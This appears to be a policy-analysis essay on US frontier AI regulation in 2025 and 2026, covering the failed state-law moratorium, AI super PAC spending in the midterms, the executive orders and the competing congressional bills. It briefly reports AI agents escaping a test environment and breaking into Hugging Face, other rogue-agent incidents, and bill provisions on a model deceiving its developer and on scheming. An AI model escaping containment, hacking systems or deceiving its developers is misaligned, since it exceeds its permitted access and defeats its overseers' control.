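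Thierer made his fullest case for a moratorium on April 3, 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025). He told a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He preferred that Congress override state rules comprehensively, but he doubted that members could agree on a federal framework, so he proposed a temporary moratorium that would let them act without one.

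He described the AI policy of the previous four years as "fear-based and over-regulatory", so Biden's record was useful to him. But most of his argument was about the number of state bills and competition with China. He quoted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a broad AI law while complaining about the burden of different state rules. That law mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than catastrophe, so campaigns about extinction can't be the only cause of the backlash.

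In May 2025 the committee put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' large tax and spending bill. The text quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This was broader than Thierer's proposal, which covered only certain new rules, though his would also have restrained the federal government.

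Thierer supported the moratorium before a House subcommittee, warning of a "Sacramento Effect" in which California's rules would bind companies everywhere. The House passed the bill on May 22, about a year after he first proposed a moratorium. Frazier and Thierer (2025) then answered common questions about the moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* while the Senate considered the bill.

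It is hard to say how much of this Thierer caused. His April submission quoted the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had already said that America shouldn't regulate the way Europe or California does. At the least, Thierer gave people who already agreed with him a policy and a name for it.

A moratorium is also unusually easy to keep ready. It needs no new agency, staff or computing threshold, and its main provision fits in one sentence. Its supporters did not have to wait for a disaster, because the tax bill was a routine policy window of the kind Kingdon described. The bill could also pass the Senate with a simple majority.

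### Who defeated the moratorium?

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes how the moratorium briefly looked likely to become law. To meet the rules for budget bills, Senate Republicans tied it to federal broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for some laws protecting children and performers, but withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

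Fewer senators disliked the idea than that count suggests. After Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The opposition was broad. More than 140 organisations, from universities to labour unions, signed an open letter, according to Tech Policy Press. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives most of the credit to public support for regulation, which Blackburn and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon expressed on the right. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, also took part, but he thinks it contributed very little compared with Bannon.

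Besides PauseAI, other groups worried about catastrophic risk lobbied against the moratorium, but child-safety and states' rights arguments probably mattered more. Blackburn's change of mind was the turning point, and she explained it by citing children, musicians and other people whom state laws protected. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to copy a performer's voice, while AI safety campaigners did not yet have a comparable law on frontier AI to defend.

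The proposal also had a weakness that didn't depend on who campaigned against it. In a review of earlier preemption laws, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress doesn't usually override state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. Differences between state laws are rarely enough to justify preemption. Preemption laws tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one, so it can make a deal with people who want regulation. That deal wasn't available for the moratorium, because Thierer had designed it for a Congress that couldn't agree on a federal rule.

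The moratorium failed in a Republican Senate partly because Republicans disagreed about it, which suggests that early campaigns for AI safety had not turned the party firmly against regulation. The split continued in 2026, when Blackburn published her own draft AI bill. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* calls the bill the main opposition to the president's AI policy and quotes Thierer's criticism of it. Some Democrats favored limiting state regulation. Thierer says in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that Governor Polis endorsed a moratorium on state AI laws.

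Supporters of preemption next tried to pass it through the annual defence bill, as the advocacy post *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* recommended, but failed again. Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave them a weaker substitute. It set up the task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. It also called for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone, which suggests that the White House regarded supporters of those laws as its most dangerous opponents in July.

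### The price of a broad alliance

Leicht's later essays are less about timing than about whom advocates work with. In September 2025 he argued against building a popular AI safety movement. He wrote that senators had taken the opposition to the moratorium seriously because it seemed genuine, and that the moratorium's supporters could have called that opposition artificial if safety groups had spent the previous year organising the populist right.

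He also thinks such a movement would be hard to steer. The most useful AI policy keeps changing, and a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Its members might be motivated more by worry about jobs or dislike of big companies, and its worst stunts would embarrass the experts. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had some success with laws against sexual images of children.

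By July 2026 Leicht was worried about the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released the draft Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules and a stronger testing centre in exchange for preempting many state laws. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that prominent safety groups rejected it outright, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements hardly discussed whether the draft would make frontier models safer.

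Leicht sees why the groups behaved this way. They expected to get a better deal later, and their partners in child safety, the unions and the populist right would never accept preemption in return for rules about frontier models. He also thinks the draft was unlikely to pass. But he is bothered by the lesson for the next politician who considers an unpopular compromise. This repeats his 2024 complaint about allies, although this time the alliance had won something large first.

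### The election money

In August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. The network started with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described industry groups trying to punish legislators who pushed state AI rules.

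People who wanted stronger rules formed super PACs in response. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated just after the November elections, compares the main groups.

| Group | Who is behind it | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost the three competitive races it chose; most of its wins were in safe seats |
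| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage found that by November 6, groups on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on federal races, while groups favouring stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. These totals exclude lobbying and state elections.

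The biggest fight was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. His defeat was a loss for the safety groups, but the industry gained little because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation.

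Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in the general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who goes to Congress two years after losing the fight over SB 1047.

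The perfect records in the table deserve some suspicion. The two groups' 11 targets were only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. In the New York primary, which avoids this problem because all the candidates were Democrats, the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

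The election was a better test of whether voters shared the industry's view. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and in an exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) thinks anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but says strong AI laws now look much more likely.

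That is far from the gloomy outlook of December 2024, but it doesn't refute Leicht, because he had expected moderate harms to raise public concern without much help from campaigners. Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles largely on several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems went out of control. Voters worried about electricity bills or rogue agents may never have heard of SB 1047.

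Leicht's warning about provoking opponents applies to the industry as well. Leading the Future was supposed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, but Hashim and Irwin write that it underestimated how much money would go to its opponents, including from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

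### Campaigning or commercial value?

An industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars will defend itself against costly laws, regardless of what activists did in 2023. The cryptocurrency industry offers a comparison, because it had not faced a campaign about risks to humanity. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that crypto super PACs spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, roughly six times what the AI industry's side spent. The crypto total included $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Crypto companies had been provoked by years of hostile regulators, but their spending shows that an industry can build a very large political fund without an AI safety movement to fight.

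Commercial value doesn't explain whom the money was used against. By mid-October, Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million of its $28.4 million total (29%) against Bores, who is known for writing a frontier safety law. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, says in an interview by Qureshi that OpenAI subpoenaed the group's general counsel at his home in 2025, while he was having dinner with his wife. Companies probably would have had the money and lawyers anyway, but the campaigns gave them specific people and groups to target. The subpoena also brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

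Commercial value also doesn't explain why donors to Leading the Future retreated in 2026, when AI companies were worth more than ever. The donors seem to have responded to their own employees and to public opinion. Opposition that shrinks when it becomes embarrassing is less lasting than Leicht feared, though the group still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

Better evidence is available, at least for California, where the official analysis of a bill lists the organisations that support and oppose it. A researcher could count how often SB 1047's opponents opposed other AI bills before and after 2024, then do the same for similar companies and trade groups in states that never had such a bill. If the campaign created lasting opposition, opposition should rise faster in California, even to mild bills. If commercial value is the main cause, opposition should grow everywhere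 as the industry does, and be strongest against the bills that would cost companies the most.

Federal lobbying reports could help in the same way, because companies must file them every quarter and name the issues they lobbied on. If the companies covered by a safety bill lobbied much more just after it appeared, and others of similar size did not, that would support Leicht's claim. The donors' private messages would reveal more, since Andreessen and Horowitz presumably told somebody at the time if they decided to build a political fund because of SB 1047.

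## What did the US government reach for when alarm rose in 2026?

By the start of 2026, anyone in Washington who wanted to regulate frontier models had existing laws and bills to work from. California and New York had frontier laws, and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had left behind two permit bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill on compulsory testing that had never come to a vote. Officials felt a crisis coming that year, and if Friedman was right, they would turn to these ideas.

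### The alarms of 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterward, especially among Trump administration officials. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, while experts and AI executives were also issuing warnings. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that it was fair to ask whether Congress was asleep at the wheel.

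Nobody died in these events, and only one of them was an accident. Elmore had warned that people may not recognise an AI disaster when it happens, but the break-in was easier to recognise than most because OpenAI itself named the cause.

### What the White House did

President Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of technology executives on May 21. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony.

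The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a company could ask whether a model it was still developing would be covered, give the government access to it, and help choose which organisations would get it early.

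The government would have access to the model for up to 30 days, ending when the developer planned to release it to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public release. A company could offer less time, or none. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called parts of the order "a rehash" of Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and recent intelligence legislation, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*, but he welcomed the voluntary testing. His description fits the order's subject matter, but the 2023 order required companies to report on their training runs. The new testing more closely resembles the two voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the AI Safety Institute in 2024.

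That institute, since renamed CAISI, doesn't appear in the June order. With a hacking model in the news, the White House turned to its security agencies, giving the leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, was one of several offices to consult. Advocates of strengthening the institutes before a crisis had hoped that officials would turn to the institutes first.

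The order improved on earlier proposals in one way, by basing its threshold on tests of what a model can do. This avoids a problem Governor Newsom had seen in computing thresholds, which can miss a small but dangerous model. But because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

On September 29, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed another order. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the new name became the government's preferred term in official documents and that the executives signed a separate accord, which was voluntary. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's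 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Within a week, Trump had also announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

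By December the force had become more demanding. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also wrote that a bill requiring the government's approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If so, the United States had something close to licensing within six months of an order in which the government refused to authorise it.

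Legislators had already put independent audits in SB 1047 and removed them from SB 53. But companies had about four weeks to find auditors, and no statute defined an independent auditor or specified what happens if one finds a serious problem. Prepared bills addressed some of these questions. Because the task force made its demand without relying on those bills, a later president could drop it just as easily.

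### Congress before the midterms

In mid-September, Congress briefly looked as if it might act too. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of a Senate draft. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

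In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Hawley had a safety bill, and John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill on kill switches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

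Kennedy tried the quickest route for his bill, which would require a kill switch that the companies control. Everett and Gold reported that he planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a normal vote but fails if a single senator objects. They judged that the chance to legislate before the midterms was essentially gone, and Congress did not pass a frontier AI law by then.

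Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes Congress's inaction to a lack of consensus among members and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. The elections were also only seven weeks away, and members wanted to be at home campaigning. Senators did have proposals. In a single week they were discussing a company-controlled off switch, a power to block models and a complete ban, but supporters of one had no particular reason to accept another. This is roughly what one reader of JohnofCharleston's essay had predicted, that a policymaker in a crisis would face many binders of proposals.

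Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two more proposals, both made by Democrats on the same day in October. A member of the House put forward a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than if no new law were passed, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. Safety advocates were furious, and the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc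 (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A company with lobbyists and lawyers can clearly prepare shelf-ready proposals too. But Hashim published his criticism three days after the leak, and he could do so quickly because a stronger text already existed for comparison. A prepared bill can therefore help advocates even when nobody is about to pass it, because they can use it to show what a weaker bill leaves out.

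### The four main bills

The oldest is Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the bill on testing at the Department of Energy. Its compulsory programme would cover developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The bill leaves the permanent system for later. According to the U.S. Senate text, officials would have to use the test results to recommend standards, certification, licensing requirements and a structure for oversight. They would study behaviours including scheming, self-replication and the ability to automate AI development. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research institute worried about extinction, found only small faults in the bill.

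Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23. It had been the core of their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, noted that the proposal went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it has done so. For a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, an independent verification organisation also judges whether the framework is good enough. These organisations are private bodies that a new office in the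 Commerce Department would license.

The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test could permit a lot of danger. A hypothetical model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because its expected loss is only $10 billion. SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable" risk was vaguer, but it would have given a court more discretion to object to such a risk.

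A verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so it has a reason to be careful. The thresholds are a weaker part of the July text, because the new office may raise them but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the office can't extend the rules to those models. CAIP's bill had included a procedure for models that its thresholds wrongly left out.

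Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It promised civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models and freedom for states to go further. Jacobs referred to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. This is coupling in Kingdon's sense, because the sponsors attached a summer incident to a remedy that covers much more than the incident.

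A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills under discussion in December. The draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, the commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

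The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE AI the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. They mainly object that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If a president signed it in March 2027, those provisions would begin in September 2028, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately.

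Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create full licensing, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verifiers rather than the government to do the testing.

Trahan has also revised FRONTIER. All three current bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but the revised FRONTIER still has no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

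### Where the provisions came from

Congressional staff rarely say whose draft they used, so the origins of most of the texts are uncertain. In the table, "documented" means that a published account traces one text to the other, "shared wording" means that the two texts contain nearly the same language, and "resemblance" means only that their ideas are similar.

| Provision | Where it appeared in 2026 | Earlier version | Link |
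|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for CAISI | Great American AI Act draft | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Documented |
| Rules for frontier developers, as a package | FRONTIER | Great American AI Act draft | Documented |
| Definitions of catastrophic risk and safety incidents | FRONTIER | SB 53 | Shared wording |
| Definition of model weights | FRONTIER | SB 1047, then SB 53 | Shared wording |
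| Yearly independent audits | FRONTIER | SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 | Resemblance |
| Independent verifiers | FRONTIER, MONITOR | A 2019 paper on regulatory markets; California's failed SB 813 | Resemblance |
| New regulator in the Commerce Department | FRONTIER, SAFE AI, MONITOR | CAIP's and Senator Romney's proposals | Resemblance |
| Compulsory government testing | Hawley-Blumenthal, SAFE AI | Voluntary tests from 2024 | Resemblance |
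| Approval before release | MONITOR | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework; CAIP's permit bills | Resemblance |
| Power to block dangerous models | FRONTIER, SAFE AI, MONITOR | Bans on risky releases in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Resemblance |
| Ability to shut a model down | Kennedy's bill | SB 1047 | Resemblance |
| Liability for unintended actions | SAFE AI | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care | Weak resemblance |
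| Limits on growth in capabilities | SAFE AI | No earlier bill | New |

Both documented links are to earlier bills in Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft included text from several bipartisan measures, including a longstanding proposal to write CAISI into law. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* identifies FRONTIER as the legislative text of one part of that draft.

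The California connection is nearly as strong. FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage) and largely the same list of ways a model might cause such harm. Its definition of a model weight comes from the vetoed SB 1047 by way of SB 53. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older, since Biden's order and Jason Matheny's testimony used it in 2023. So text from a failed state campaign reached Congress, but only after Senator Wiener reused it in a milder bill that passed.

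The drafters also seem to have moved the bill closer to California's rules. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft lacked the states' requirement that a catastrophe arise from a single incident and didn't count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident. The July bill includes the requirement and counts such deception.

Unlike California's SB 53, FRONTIER counts the loss of control of a model as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The June draft had already left out the requirement of actual harm, before OpenAI's disclosure showed why that might be necessary.

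The idea of independent verifiers has a longer history outside Congress. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators to compete in overseeing AI. The nonprofit Fathom later backed SB 813, a California bill that proposed a similar scheme and died in committee in 2025. Fathom's chief executive endorsed FRONTIER and praised a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes, according to the announcement reproduced by Capitol Releases. That makes Fathom the best candidate for an outside group whose idea entered a federal bill, though the endorsement doesn't show who wrote the clause.

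CAIP has a weaker claim to have influenced MONITOR. Its audit-based permits resemble Schiff's combination of licences and verifiers, but CAIP had closed before the alarm began, and there is no public sign that Schiff's staff used its text. Schiff wrote in September that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, so he could have come across the idea in many places. In the same essay he favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which is closer to what SAFE AI would do with government evaluators.

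More of these provisions probably came from SB 1047 than from any other text. For example, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that the bill would have barred developers from using unreasonably risky models, as well as from releasing them. SAFE AI's tests before internal use address the same danger. The provisions that Wiener had to drop to get a law in 2025 look much like the ones that members of Congress proposed in 2026.

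The limits on growth in capabilities are the only part of SAFE AI with no obvious precedent in a bill. They may also be the part that matters most to people who fear a sudden jump in AI abilities. Another proposal, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors, but tracking is much weaker than a power to limit.

### What happened to preemption

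The June draft would have overridden the state laws it resembled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When FRONTIER appeared in July, its sponsors still said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, preemption of stronger state laws had disappeared from all three leading bills, a change Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

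This partly vindicates the groups that rejected the June draft in the hope of a better offer. They now have three better offers, though none is law. FRONTIER may also have lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, because of the change. He hasn't formally joined the revised version, and it isn't clear whether preemption is the reason. Trahan says she is still talking to him. In December, SAFE AI was the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican supporter.

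### How prepared the advocates were

Segerie has admitted that his French think tank, CeSIA, was too slow after Mythos. CeSIA already works on persuading officials, so too much research can't explain the delay. A group with the right contacts and a clear position may still lose the first weeks of a crisis deciding what to do.

A memo written for an event in early 2026 had warned people in AI policy to expect a moment like February 2020, just before the pandemic took over public life, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in politics. When its author asked people what they would do then, they most often said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew.

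He wanted every organisation to write a runbook, a checklist of specific tasks that staff can start immediately, for the one to three crises it considered most likely. He recommended updating it twice a year. The runbook would cover details that policy proposals leave out, such as who will phone which office on the first morning. He also suggested working backwards from the checklist to find preparation that still needs to be done. For example, if a task depends on knowing the staff of a particular committee, someone has to get to know them before the crisis.

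The memo acknowledges that a group that declares a crisis too early may damage everyone else's credibility. Its author expected people to make the opposite mistake and wait too long because they feared looking foolish.

When he published the memo after the Hugging Face break-in, he added that some people had found this kind of planning very helpful in their response. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he doesn't name the groups or say what they achieved, and people whose planning didn't help had less reason to write to him.

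People in the field also disagreed about whether 2026 was the time to use such plans. Some thought the political opening had already come. Others expected at least one bigger shock, and compared a true opening to the Wall Street crash of 1929 or Pearl Harbor, after which governments mobilised on an enormous scale. By that standard, a voluntary testing scheme and a new task force are a minor response. But a group that waits for an event of that size may never use its plans.

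### Is political will now scarcer than ideas?

Segerie argues that it is, and the events of September support him. Hawley and Blumenthal couldn't get a vote on their bill, and the White House chose voluntary rules despite three years of proposals for binding ones. More white papers would have done little about the president's opposition or the approaching elections.

The events of the autumn are harder to reconcile with Segerie's view. Hashim and colleagues observe that politicians went from vague statements about acting to concrete bill text within a few months. This could mean that willingness to act is no longer so scarce. It could equally mean that ideas were never the problem, because once members of Congress wanted a bill, their staff produced one in weeks from state laws and older drafts. The second reading supports Segerie, and there is good evidence for it, since the June draft became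 FRONTIER in seven weeks.

The number of bills is a poor measure of political will because a member of Congress can introduce one with little effort, as the many failed AI bills of 2023 and 2024 showed. Votes would be a better measure, but Congress hadn't voted on any of these bills by early December. Most of the sponsors were Democrats, whose party was about to take control of Congress but not the White House.

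Yet willing politicians can still need help drafting a bill, as the SAFE AI sponsors did. When the three members of Congress, from both parties, published their outline in November, Beyer said they were seeking input on the legislation from experts and safety leaders. An outside group with a workable clause on limiting the growth of capabilities could have given it to them, while a group with only a paper arguing for such limits would first have had to draft one.

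The resulting draft also leaves CAISI to decide how to measure growth in a model's capabilities, how much growth is too much, and how an inspector would notice that a company had exceeded its limit. These are difficult research questions that political will can't answer. Segerie is probably right about what keeps a bill from passing this year, but if one passes next year, CAISI will need the answers within months.

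No law has passed as of December, but the alarm could still lead to one. The cyber reporting law came 15 months after SolarWinds, and 15 months from the announcement of Mythos would be July 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors have a few weeks to revise it before they have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the president's task force is waiting to see which companies have hired an auditor.
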